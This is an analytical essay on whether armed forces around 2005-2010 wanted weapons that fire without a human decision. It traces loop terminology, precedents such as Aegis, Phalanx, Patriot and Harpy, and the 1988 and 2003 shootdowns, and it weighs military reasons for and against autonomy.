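# Did armed forces in the late 2000s want robots that fire without a human decision?

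## What would it mean to remove the human from the firing decision?

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Between about 2005 and 2010, engineers, journalists and officers disagreed about whether armed forces, above all those of the United States, wanted such weapons. Peter W. Singer, then a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought the outcome more or less settled. He wrote in *In the Loop?* (2009) that "autonomous armed robots are coming to war". He also quoted the opposite view, from Eliot Cohen, a military scholar who had served in the State Department: "People will always want humans in the loop." Both claims are hard to test as stated, because Cohen's depends on what counts as being in the loop, and Singer's on who would want the robots and how badly.

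The disagreement followed a very fast build-up. American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots. According to *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009), they had 150 there at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 at the end of 2008, by which time the US inventory of drones (unmanned aircraft) had reached 5,331. The 12,000 figure is uncertain. The Department of Defense's 25-year plan, the *FY 2009-2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), gives "more than 6,000" ground robots bought and sent to Iraq and Afghanistan combined, about half of Singer's number for Iraq alone, though the roadmap's figure may be older.

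Most of these machines carried no weapon. The ground robots mainly searched for roadside bombs, and the most common drone, the Raven, was a four-pound camera plane that soldiers threw into the air. People steered the armed robots and fired their weapons by remote control. Operators controlled SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a gun mount, over a radio link or a fibre-optic wire. An unmanned machine was therefore not necessarily autonomous, though the two words were easily confused. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the aircraft for attacks deep in enemy territory should be unmanned by 2010, and a fleet that people in Nevada flew and fired entirely by remote control would have met it.

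### The steps of an attack

The Department of Defense's 2007 joint targeting doctrine, still in force in 2009, made firing the fifth of six steps in an attack. The steps were find (detect a possible target), fix (work out what and where it is), track (keep it in view), target (select it and approve the attack), engage (fire) and assess (check the result).

Approval happens in the step called "target". The staff check the attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when and against whom force may be used), choose a weapon and obtain a decision. The order goes out to whoever will shoot only after that decision. The firing decision is the choice to use a weapon against a particular target at a particular moment, and the person who makes it need not be the person who pulls the trigger. The doctrine allows a much shorter approval when the aircraft that finds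 the target can also attack it.

A Predator drone might circle over a road in Afghanistan where a truck has stopped and two men are digging at the verge. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-1B Predator*, the aircraft carries two laser-guided Hellfire missiles. A pilot flies it and commands the mission, and a second crew member works the cameras and weapons. They can do this from the United States over a satellite link. They see the men on video, judge whether they are burying a bomb or mending a ditch, obtain approval, hold a laser on the truck and fire. Part of the attack is already automatic, since the missile steers itself to the laser spot.

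Engineers could hand more of the sequence to software, and three common terms describe how much control a person keeps. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot fire until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the machine can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and fires on targets, and no person can intervene in time. The table applies this to the truck. Only the remote-control column describes the Predator as it was; the other three are hypothetical.

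| Step | Remote control | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew notices the truck on video | Software flags the truck | Software flags the truck | Software flags the truck |
| Identify | Crew judges who the men are | Software proposes an answer, crew checks it | Software classifies the men, a person watches | Software classifies the men |
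| Select | Crew or commander picks the truck | Software proposes the truck | Software picks the truck | Software picks the truck |
| Approve | A person approves this attack | A person approves this attack | No approval, but a person can stop the attack | No approval, and nobody can stop the attack in time |
| Fire | Crew member fires | Software fires after approval | Software fires unless a person stops it | Software fires |
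| Assess | Crew studies the video | Crew, with software's help | Software, with a person watching | Software, or people who arrive later |

Remote control is the strictest way of keeping a human in the loop. The table shows how much can change while the approval row stays the same. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argued that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A toaster and a land mine both run with no human in the loop once activated, but people worry only about the land mine. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone of the period, took off, flew its route and landed at the click of a mouse. It had a great deal of autonomy, but none over weapons, because its job was to carry cameras and radar.

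### Approval, blanket approval and veto

The phrase "no human trigger" does not specify what the person does instead. A person might approve each shot, approve a class of targets within some area in advance, or have only a veto.

The robotics professor Noel Sharkey drew finer lines. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, ranked five arrangements:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
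2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. Software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement.

A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on it at level 4 and out of it at level 5. "In the loop" therefore covers a wide range of involvement, from an officer who studies the men on the road for twenty minutes to one who clicks "yes" on the software's suggestion because it has usually been right.

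Blanket approval of a kind of target is hard to classify. In his essay on the laws of war, Singer sketched a checklist that a robot might run through before firing: whether the target is a Soviet-made T-80 tank, whether it is in an authorised free-fire zone, and whether any friendly troops or civilians are within 200 metres. If the target passes every check, the robot fires without anyone's further approval. The commander who sent it out could fairly claim to have authorised the attack, having picked the zone and the kind of target, but nobody chose that particular tank at that moment. On the definition above, then, no human made the firing decision. Scharre and Horowitz draw the line in the same place. They consider the human out of the loop if a person launches a weapon to search an area for any enemy radar, for example, without knowing which one it will hit and without being able to follow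 or halt it.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, would drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" altogether, because which one applies depends on which process the loop is meant to cover. His example is a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only keeping the right distance from the car in front.

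Ekelhof (2018) raised a different objection in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, after talking with more than fifty military practitioners. On her account, targeting is a long process that runs from political guidance through intelligence work and legal checks to the final strike, and intelligence staff arguably perform 85 to 90 per cent of it. People have largely selected the targets before anyone is in a position to fire. This seems right for a bridge or a headquarters that has been on a list for weeks. It applies much less to the truck, which was on nobody's list that morning. A target like that has to be identified and approved on the spot, and it matters a good deal who or what does this.

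A human veto can also have very little effect. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used the term "fully autonomous weapons" both for weapons with no human in the loop and for those whose supervision is so limited that it amounts to none. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons defined "autonomous weapon system" more broadly, to include every weapon that can select targets and fire under supervision.

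Human approval can also be a weak safeguard. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its computer had displayed the aircraft as a probable enemy fighter. Singer described the crew as having "only veto power", but in his own account the system was in its least autonomous mode and the crew authorised the shot, although the radar and radio data in front of them showed a civilian aircraft. This is arguably worse than having only a veto, and by any of the definitions above there were humans in the loop. In *Guest Post*, a 2010 blog essay, MacIver, an engineer with some funding from a US military research agency, granted that a human still made the final decision to kill, but doubted how much comfort to take from this once machines had processed the information behind it.

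In its 2009 roadmap, the Department of Defense wrote that the decision to fire from an unmanned system would stay "under the full control of a human operator" for a significant period. But it expected to automate many other parts of the firing sequence, and it left open the possibility of fully automating the decision itself once people had resolved the legal and safety problems. Readers could therefore cite the passage as evidence of either continued human control or a trend toward full automation.

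### What "the military wants this" can mean

The word "want" needs the same treatment. Evidence that an armed force wants an autonomous weapon comes in five grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. Forecast: someone in the armed forces predicts that the weapon will be possible.
2. Research: the armed forces pay for work on the technology.
3. Requirement: they state formally that they need a weapon with this ability.
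4. Fielding: they buy the weapon and issue it to units.
5. Authorisation: commanders permit units to use it in this way.

Each of these can happen without the next. The 2009 roadmap is a forecast. The Department of Defense stated that the document identified no requirements and committed no funds, and that its vision did not imply any decision to pursue the systems in it. The Air Force's own plan for unmanned aircraft, published the same year, needs the same careful reading. An officer who predicts that machines will one day be able to pick targets may be hoping for it, dreading it, or extrapolating.

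Research spending is better evidence, because the money could have gone to something else, but armed forces fund research on many things they never buy. In the budget for fiscal 2009, the department set aside $1,291 million for research and testing on unmanned ground vehicles and $33 million for buying them. For drones, it set aside $1,347 million for research and testing and $1,876 million for purchases. These totals cover all kinds of unmanned vehicles, and the $33 million probably misses much wartime buying, since Singer records a single 2008 contract worth $286 million for up to 3,000 bomb-disposal robots. Even so, anyone who judged the Army's commitment to ground robots by its research spending would have greatly overestimated it.

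A requirement is the first grade at which the institution itself, and not just a researcher or planner, states a need. The U.S. Air Force traces the Predator to a requirement for constant surveillance and the ability to kill, which is a request for an armed drone but not an autonomous one. A solicitation (a published government call for proposals) may be evidence of research if it is for an experiment, or of a requirement if it is for a product.

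Military requirements often produce no working system, or produce one only slowly. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested ground robots, but some wanted abilities that the technology of the day could not provide, so the Pentagon could only start research. The Army planned to buy 780 Aquila reconnaissance drones for $560 million, but it kept adding requirements. By 1987 it had spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes, and the programme was then cancelled.

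Scharre and Horowitz list two American projects for weapons that hunt for their own targets, LOCAAS (against tanks) and Tacit Rainbow (against radars). Both reached the experimental stage but never entered service. A third such weapon, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, entered service in the 1980s, but the Navy gave it up in the 1990s. Fielding a weapon is strong evidence that a force wanted it at the time, though the force may later change its mind.

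Authorisation is also separate from capability, because a weapon may be able to do things that its users are not permitted to do with it. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". DiNapoli quotes the remark as an example of officials using the idea of the loop to explain policy. Pelini was also treating permission as a separate question from technology.

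The grades rank evidence, and the steps they describe need not happen in order. Soldiers in Iraq once strapped Claymore mines to MARCBOTs, $5,000 scouting robots that look like toy trucks, and sent them down alleys to kill insurgents. They put an armed robot into action without a requirement or purchase for one. In 2009 nobody had authorised a robot to pick out insurgents on its own, but no such robot worked, so the lack of authorisation tells us little about what anyone wanted.

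### Whose want?

Different parts of the armed forces wanted different things from robots. According to the Department of Defense, the regional commanders who ran operations ranked reconnaissance and surveillance first among their needs for unmanned systems, and two of them were asking for robots that could map tunnels. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was running a race for cars that could drive themselves through city traffic. The Army's plan for its future brigades had two soldiers supervising ten ground robots, which would still need human permission to fire. The Marine Corps and Carnegie Mellon University had built Gladiator, an armed robot the size of a golf cart, with the idea that software upgrades would later make it fully autonomous. Singer reported that military lawyers were uneasy about any robot that was both armed and autonomous, because they could not tell who would be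 responsible for its mistakes.

These groups also sometimes misunderstood one another. In 1980 the Army planned a remote-controlled anti-tank vehicle, a commercial all-terrain buggy fitted with missiles. Congress thought the buggy too small to take on Soviet tanks, and the programme died. The Army concluded that Congress objected to arming robots at all. According to Robert Finkelstein, a veteran robotics scientist whom Singer interviewed, that misreading kept weapons off American ground robots for almost a decade.

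## Which weapons could already fire without a human trigger?

American ground robots mostly had no guns in the 1980s, but the Navy and the Army's air defence units were fielding weapons that could select a target and fire at it by themselves. By 2009 commentators were citing these weapons as a precedent, arguing that a robot that did the same would be nothing new because armed forces had trusted software to fire for decades. *Killbots Are Your Friends* (2009), a commentary on the military news site StrategyPage, compared such robots to homing torpedoes, cruise missiles and naval mines that explode only under certain types of ship.

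Some of the examples are weak precedents because people had chosen the target and a machine handled the steering or the timing. A cruise missile flies to a location that a person has given it. Singer started his own history with the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when a bomber should release its load, and went on to a B-52 over Iraq in 1991 whose navigation computer opened the doors and dropped the bombs. Air defences and weapons that look for a target after launch are much better precedents.

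### Ship and base defences

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. A radar that can follow more than 100 targets at once feeds a computer, which can assign the ship's missiles to them. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system, "from detection to kill". Singer lists four modes:

- In Semi-Automatic, people work with the system to judge what to shoot at and when. The human is in the loop.
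- In Automatic Special, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to carry them out. This is close to blanket approval.
- In Automatic, the operators still receive the data, but the system works without them. They are on the loop.
- In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates is best to save the ship from a hit.

According to Singer, people can override Aegis in all four of its modes, so none of them formally takes the human out of the loop. In Casualty mode, however, a crew may have only seconds to intervene.

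Aegis works partly from rules that people enter beforehand. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists some of the rules used aboard the cruiser *Vincennes*. One labelled an unidentified aircraft as an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another alerted the crew to incoming aircraft 15 to 30 miles away. Rules like these can identify a supersonic attacker reasonably well, but it would be hard to write one that determines whether a man with a shovel is an enemy.

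Phalanx, a ship's last defence against missiles, is a fast-firing gun with its own radar that has been in production since 1978. According to the US Navy, it can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check the result autonomously. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds, so a gun that waited for an officer to approve each burst would often fire too late. People still decide when to let it fire. On the day the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode, but the crew had it on "hold fire", which kept it from firing by itself. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, describes a similar choice in a system that links a ship's sensors and weapons. That system can recommend an attack to the operators or, in automatic mode, carry it out.

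The Navy also adapted Phalanx for use on land, according to its engineering command, NAVSEA. This version, C-RAM, protected American bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar rounds. Singer wrote that it fired "without human command". But *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations where operators can track and identify a target before the gun engages it, and a heat camera that helps them confirm incoming threats on land. C-RAM could probably fire with or without a human command, and Singer's remark does not show how often crews let it fire on its own. Its targets were shells and rockets in flight, which carried no people.

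*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of contact with the Army's Patriot missile system, describes its two modes. Semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop, while automatic mode leaves the operator "on the loop", with few chances to influence how the computer conducts the attack. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where there was far more to mistake for a target. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was to leave automatic mode off. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for people to take part in every step.

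By 1991 at the latest, the United States had fielded a weapon that could fire without a human trigger and had authorised crews to use it that way. This is strong evidence that it wanted such weapons to stop missiles, but not that it wanted them for other purposes.

### Weapons that search after launch

Homing weapons are older still. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, traces their American history to Fido, an air-dropped torpedo first used in combat in May 1943. Fido used underwater microphones to find and follow German submarines. Work counts it as only semi-autonomous because a person had already selected the submarine.

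He puts the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, in the same class. One bomb releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each warhead finds its own vehicle to attack. This case is more awkward because a person had chosen only the group, not the individual vehicles, and only the sensors could have distinguished a tank from a civilian truck in the same column.

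The American Harpoon, an anti-ship missile in service since the 1970s, is also a borderline case. A crew normally fires it at a ship they have located, and the missile turns on its radar for the last part of the flight. The crew can also fire it along a bearing with only a rough idea of the distance, and it then attacks a ship that its radar finds. Because the crew has chosen only a direction, the missile could attack a tanker that is closer than the enemy destroyer.

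Israel's Harpy is an autonomous weapon. This small drone carries a warhead and circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signals, then dives into the radar. Scharre and Horowitz used this kind of weapon as their example of a human out of the loop.

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, needed even less human involvement once activated. It sat anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships, listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo at any it heard. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

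He also explains why LOCAAS, the experimental flying weapon, never entered service. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders worried that it would attack the wrong thing, and that the risk would grow as it searched longer and over a larger area. A data link would have let a person check, but it would have added cost and a signal that an enemy could attack. Work was defending the Pentagon's record, so he had a reason to stress its caution. Still, the technology was available and the department declined it.

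### The border guns

The guns that South Korea and Israel developed for their borders are the closest precedent for the robots in dispute, because they search for people, while all of these other weapons search for machines.

South Korea's SGR-A1, made by Samsung Techwin, is a machine gun on a fixed mount with cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), it can spot a target two miles away by day and one mile at night, shoot up to 800 metres, call out a warning, and recognise raised hands as surrender. Samsung told the trade site SecurityInformed that its sentries were in place along the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

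Accounts conflict on whether the gun could fire by itself. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told an engineers' institute that the ultimate decision about shooting "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from this that the robot could make the decision, but the word "should" is weak evidence for that. Samsung's other statements were plainer. It insisted to the magazine *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire" at what they detect.

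Outsiders claimed otherwise. California Polytechnic State University, in a report for the US Office of Naval Research, said the gun had an autonomous function. Anderson (2010), in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*, quoted Colin Allen, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, as saying that guns in the zone "can target and fire without human decision" and cannot tell a child from an adult. But Allen had not built the gun, and Velez-Green points out that Samsung, which had, could hardly have admitted to automatic fire after the bad press about killer robots on the border. He concluded that no outsider could be sure whether the gun could fire automatically.

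The evidence is thinner for Israel's Samson. StrategyPage's *Must Have Autonomous Combat Robots* (2009) describes both Samson Jr. and the SGR-A1 as remote-controlled, with software that detects a person and alerts an operator, who decides whether the person is hostile and worth firing on. StrategyPage is neither a manufacturer nor a government, but it had just argued that autonomous weapons were not new, so it had no obvious reason to understate what these guns could do.

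The SGR-A1 could have fired on its own only if Samsung's denials were false, or if they described a setting that someone could change. None of these accounts shows that South Korea permitted this, or that either gun ever shot anyone without a human trigger.

### The accidents of 1988, 2003 and 2007

Writers of the period held up three accidents as warnings about automated weapons. Only the Patriot shootdowns really fit.

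On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Singer thought the crew had deferred to the computer, but investigators for the US Department of Defense found almost the opposite.

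Aegis could not identify aircraft types. One sailor labelled the flight "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for aircraft coming out of Iran. Another saw a military transponder code on his console and announced that the flight was an F-14 fighter. He had left the device pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A third crew member then put the F-14 label on the large screen.

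The crew also got the altitude wrong. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily past 12,000 feet, while a sailor with the correct reading in front of him called out that it was descending. Medical experts who advised the investigators put this down to stress and to his having already made up his mind. One officer jumped up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard.

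Firing also took several deliberate human steps. The ship's crew told their superiors that they intended to fire, and the superiors agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. The officer coordinating air defence pressed the wrong buttons several times, and each time the system only prompted him to select a weapon. The first missile left 17 seconds after the captain turned the firing key, once two other people had pressed the right buttons.

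Human judgement failed here. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the machine's data alone, and Work has since suggested that better automation might have prevented the disaster. The large screens did not help, because they could not show live altitude. Because the US military was investigating itself, its conclusion that nobody was culpable is easy to doubt. Its finding that the aircraft was climbing is more reliable, because sailors on a nearby frigate had also seen the climb.

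The machine played a much larger part in 2003. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F-18 in April, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed a battery to fire at those in self-defence. Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that there would be a second look before any further shot.

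Hawley describes how this led to the loss of the F-18. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F-18. Nobody had decided to fire at anything. The officer had either forgotten which mode the batteries were in or never known.

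An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and blamed the Army, which had trained its crews to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, took a similar view, finding that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that the signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves had worked very poorly. The batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in a sky with some 41,000 allied flights, so even a tiny rate of error was dangerous. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war. Machine judgement failed first, but the people who were supposed to catch the errors were also badly prepared. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers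 had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had declined.

No one made a judgement about a target in the South African accident. On 12 October 2007, at the Lohatla training centre, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung to the left and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. People immediately suspected the computer, and The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) carried a subheading about a software glitch. But the defence minister, Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, told parliament that the crews had set all the guns to manual that day, had clamped the barrels on ground targets, and were not using the mode in which a computer sets the safety limits. Technicians had just repaired the gun after a stoppage.

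A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that a part connecting a selector lever to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence computing specialist, disputed the finding on negligence because the stops that should have limited the gun's swing were apparently not in place. Nearly three years later, Anderson still presented the accident as a field test of an autonomous robot.

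### From missiles to people

Armed forces already had weapons that could fire without a human trigger before 2009. Cohen's claim that people will always want humans in the loop was already false for Scud missiles. That does not mean anyone wanted robots to pick out human beings. The table compares three real weapons with the kind of robot under debate.

| | Phalanx | CAPTOR mine | Harpy | Robot that hunts insurgents (hypothetical) |
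|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Missile or aircraft | Submarine | Radar | Person |
| How it recognises the target | Speed and path | Sound | Radar signal | Weapons, clothing, behaviour |
| Place | Air around a ship | Deep water | Area chosen before launch | Street or village |
| Length of search for one target | Seconds | Up to months | Hours | Hours or days |
| Likely mistake | Friendly or civilian aircraft | Friendly submarine | Wrong radar, or bystanders near it | Civilian, or soldier who is surrendering |

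The motive also differs. A crew switches on Phalanx because they could lose the ship if they waited for approval, whereas troops who see two men digging beside a road in Afghanistan can usually take a few minutes to look again. A navy could therefore badly want Phalanx and have no use for a robot that decides whether to shoot the men. Phalanx's targets are also much easier to define, since a mortar round cannot surrender and few harmless objects fly like one.

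Weapons whose software selects objects as targets can still kill people. Aegis and Patriot can fire at crewed aircraft, Harpoon sinks crewed ships, and a Harpy may kill the soldiers who run the radar it attacks.

Arguably, all these differences are matters of degree. Deep water has no civilians in it, and the strip between the two Koreas has almost none. Velez-Green used this lack of civilians to defend a border gun that fires by itself under supervision. He argued that anyone who gets within range is presumably a combatant, and Samsung's engineers had programmed the gun to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. The presumption fails for Allen's stray child and for a North Korean soldier trying to defect. But each step from the mine to the border gun looks fairly small, and Singer expected exceptions of this kind to accumulate.

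Patriot's history gives the worry some support. The Army took over software meant for nuclear war and at first told crews not to use its automatic mode. It then used that mode against Scuds, and by 2003 was relying on it in airspace full of allied aircraft. Formal supervision gave little protection. Hawley writes that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console satisfied the requirement for human control, and that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

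But the armed forces also moved towards more human control. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own initiative, even in self-defence, and the Defense Science Board called for more control by operators. The Pentagon could have had LOCAAS but turned it down. According to Work, the United States restricted its autonomous weapons by type of target, search area and length of search. These are all matters of degree, but they can still be real limits.

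These precedents are good evidence that American forces would accept automatic fire when the target was easy to recognise and there was little time to react or little else nearby that could be hit. They do little to show that armed forces wanted robots to choose human targets. The only weapons in this section that looked for people were South Korean and Israeli, and the better evidence indicates that a person fired them.

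## Why might a military want this, and why might it refuse?

A robot that patrols a village seldom faces anything as fast as a missile, so anyone who wanted it to fire without approval needed reasons other than those behind Phalanx and Patriot. Thomas Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, had already supplied most of them in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), an article in *Parameters*, the journal of the Army War College. The physicist Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, summarised its reasoning in *US killer robot policy* (2013). Adams thought that people were becoming the most vulnerable and burdensome parts of the systems they crewed, and the ones that most limited performance. He thought remote-controlled machines would need full autonomy to fall back on, because an enemy could disrupt their radio links. He also expected war to become too fast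 and too complex for people to direct.

It is unclear whether Adams wanted this. Singer quotes his warning that technology was leading to "a place where we may not want to go" but probably could not avoid. Adams also wrote, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted, that future generations might consider tactical warfare "properly the business of machines". The article is a forecast by someone who no longer spoke for the Army, and it matters here mainly for the reasons it gives.

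### Reasons to remove the human

Many of the usual arguments for military robots don't bear on whether a robot should fire without a human decision. Singer reports that people in the field recommended robots for work that was dull, dirty or dangerous. He also thought that Congress set its 2000 goal for unmanned aircraft mainly because politicians believed the public would no longer tolerate casualties. Remote control already addresses the danger to soldiers, and it gives the person deciding whether to fire more time. Soldiers who burst into a room have a split second to tell an enemy from a civilian, but a remote-controlled robot can wait to see who shoots, because no soldier dies if it reacts too late.

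A better argument for autonomy is that an enemy can stop a robot from firing by breaking its radio link, if the robot needs a distant operator's approval. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, noted that a vehicle moving at 25 miles an hour covers almost 37 feet every second, so a satellite-guided bomb needs several position updates a second to hit it, and these require a high-capacity link. A weapon that recognises the vehicle with its own sensor doesn't need the updates, so the enemy has no link to jam. But this is an argument for letting the weapon steer itself in the last seconds, when a person may already have picked the vehicle.

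A robot that loses contact also has other options. The PackBot, a bomb-disposal robot that American troops used in Iraq, could drive itself back to where it had started. But a missile in flight cannot return, so its designers have to choose between letting it attack without contact and wasting it.

Speed matters on the ground too, though less than it does against missiles. One version of the PackBot located snipers by sound and laser and automatically aimed an infrared beam at them. An American officer pointed out to Singer that such a machine could just as well shoot the sniper. The case for letting it do so is that the sniper may escape while an operator decides whether to fire. That would matter, but much less than losing a ship. It is also unclear how a robot that detects a shot could distinguish between one fired by an insurgent and one fired by a frightened policeman.

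The clearest military need was for a weapon that could find missile launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews drove Scud launchers out of hiding, fired from sites they had surveyed beforehand and disappeared. According to Watts, allied aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, but researchers later could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any. He thought large numbers of LOCAAS, the experimental flying weapon, might solve the problem by searching a wide area all at once. In late 2005 Lockheed Martin's programme manager put the price at about $75,000 each if the government bought 50,000. No air force could assign a pilot to each of 50,000 small missiles. This need, however, was for robots that hunt launchers rather than people.

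### How many robots can one person supervise?

Remote control saves little manpower unless one operator can supervise several machines, as in the Army's plan for two soldiers to manage ten ground robots. Singer cites evidence that this is very hard. Performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when an operator controlled two drones instead of one, and a NATO study called the goal of one operator controlling several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". Singer adds that these cases involved no shooting.

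He does not name the NATO study or say where the 50 per cent figure comes from, and its meaning depends on what the researchers measured. If each drone did half as well, two drones accomplished about as much as one had before, and the second was a waste of money. If the operator only took longer to answer questions, the loss might be acceptable on a quiet patrol.

Requiring a person to approve each shot could create a bottleneck. Suppose that two people supervise ten robots, that each robot sends a request to fire once every two minutes, and that a supervisor needs 30 seconds to judge each request. Every two minutes the robots create 10 × 30 = 300 seconds of work, but the supervisors have only 2 × 120 = 240 seconds, so they answer eight requests and leave two. After ten minutes, ten requests are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half minutes before anyone looks at the target.

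The two supervisors could keep up by spending 24 seconds on each request, if the requests came at even intervals and neither supervisor ever looked away. A third supervisor would bring their combined available time to 360 seconds, but would use up some of the savings. A commander could instead give blanket approval in advance, and hurried supervisors might well do much the same informally.

The result depends heavily on how often the robots request a decision. If each of the ten robots finds a possible target once an hour, judging the targets takes 300 of the supervisors' 7,200 seconds, or about 4 per cent. Most patrols in Iraq were presumably closer to this than to a request every two minutes. But in an ambush, all ten robots might send requests at once, and the last would wait two minutes for a supervisor.

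The workload evidence supports autonomy in driving and flying much more than autonomy in firing, because an operator who no longer has to steer has more attention left for approving shots. The need for approval limits how fast the operator can fire only in a fight with many targets a minute. Adams seems to have had something like that in mind when he wrote of weapons "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct.

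### Reasons to refuse

Commanders do not give up control easily. According to Watts, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan in late 2001 required the secretary of defense to approve strikes on most newly found targets, which sometimes caused long delays. By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Pentagon had greatly reduced such delays. On 7 April, 12 minutes after the decision to attack, bombs from a B-1 hit a building in Baghdad where commanders believed Iraqi leaders were meeting. The Air Force had made the human process much faster without removing anyone's approval.

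Armed forces also have reason to be wary of very capable robots. The psychologist Robert Epstein told Singer that the military would want a robot that could learn and react, but not one that was too creative, "just like with soldiers". He doubted that anyone could limit a robot once it was really capable.

Friendly fire is a less clear argument against autonomy than the Patriot shootdowns might suggest, because people make the same mistake. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan saw flashes on the ground, thought insurgents were firing at him, and dropped a 500-pound bomb without the permission he needed. The bomb killed four Canadian soldiers on a training exercise and wounded eight others. A good machine might have done better, but the military could find the pilot guilty of dereliction of duty. A Navy officer whom Singer quotes asked who would be accountable if an autonomous aircraft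 had dropped the bomb: the programmers, the squadron's commander, or the senior commander who had authorised its use. The risk of being blamed gave both commanders an obvious reason to refuse such an aircraft.

Senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers also objected to autonomous weapons at a 2003 meeting, according to an account by John Canning, a Navy scientist, that Gubrud retells. They assumed that robots could not meet the legal duty of discrimination, which means telling lawful targets from civilians and from soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded. They did not expect ever to be able to approve such a weapon. American weapons must pass a legal review, so their objection could have blocked one. Canning was looking for a way around the objection, so he had little reason to invent it.

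Watts, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, thought the main obstacle was "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". His main evidence was LOCAAS, whose designers had expected target recognition to be the hardest part. It went surprisingly well, but the Air Force still insisted on adding a data link so that a person could stay in the loop, and by 2007 it seemed ready to let the project end. Watts also cited the Army's decision to drop a similar missile, the LAM, but conceded that cost may have played a part.

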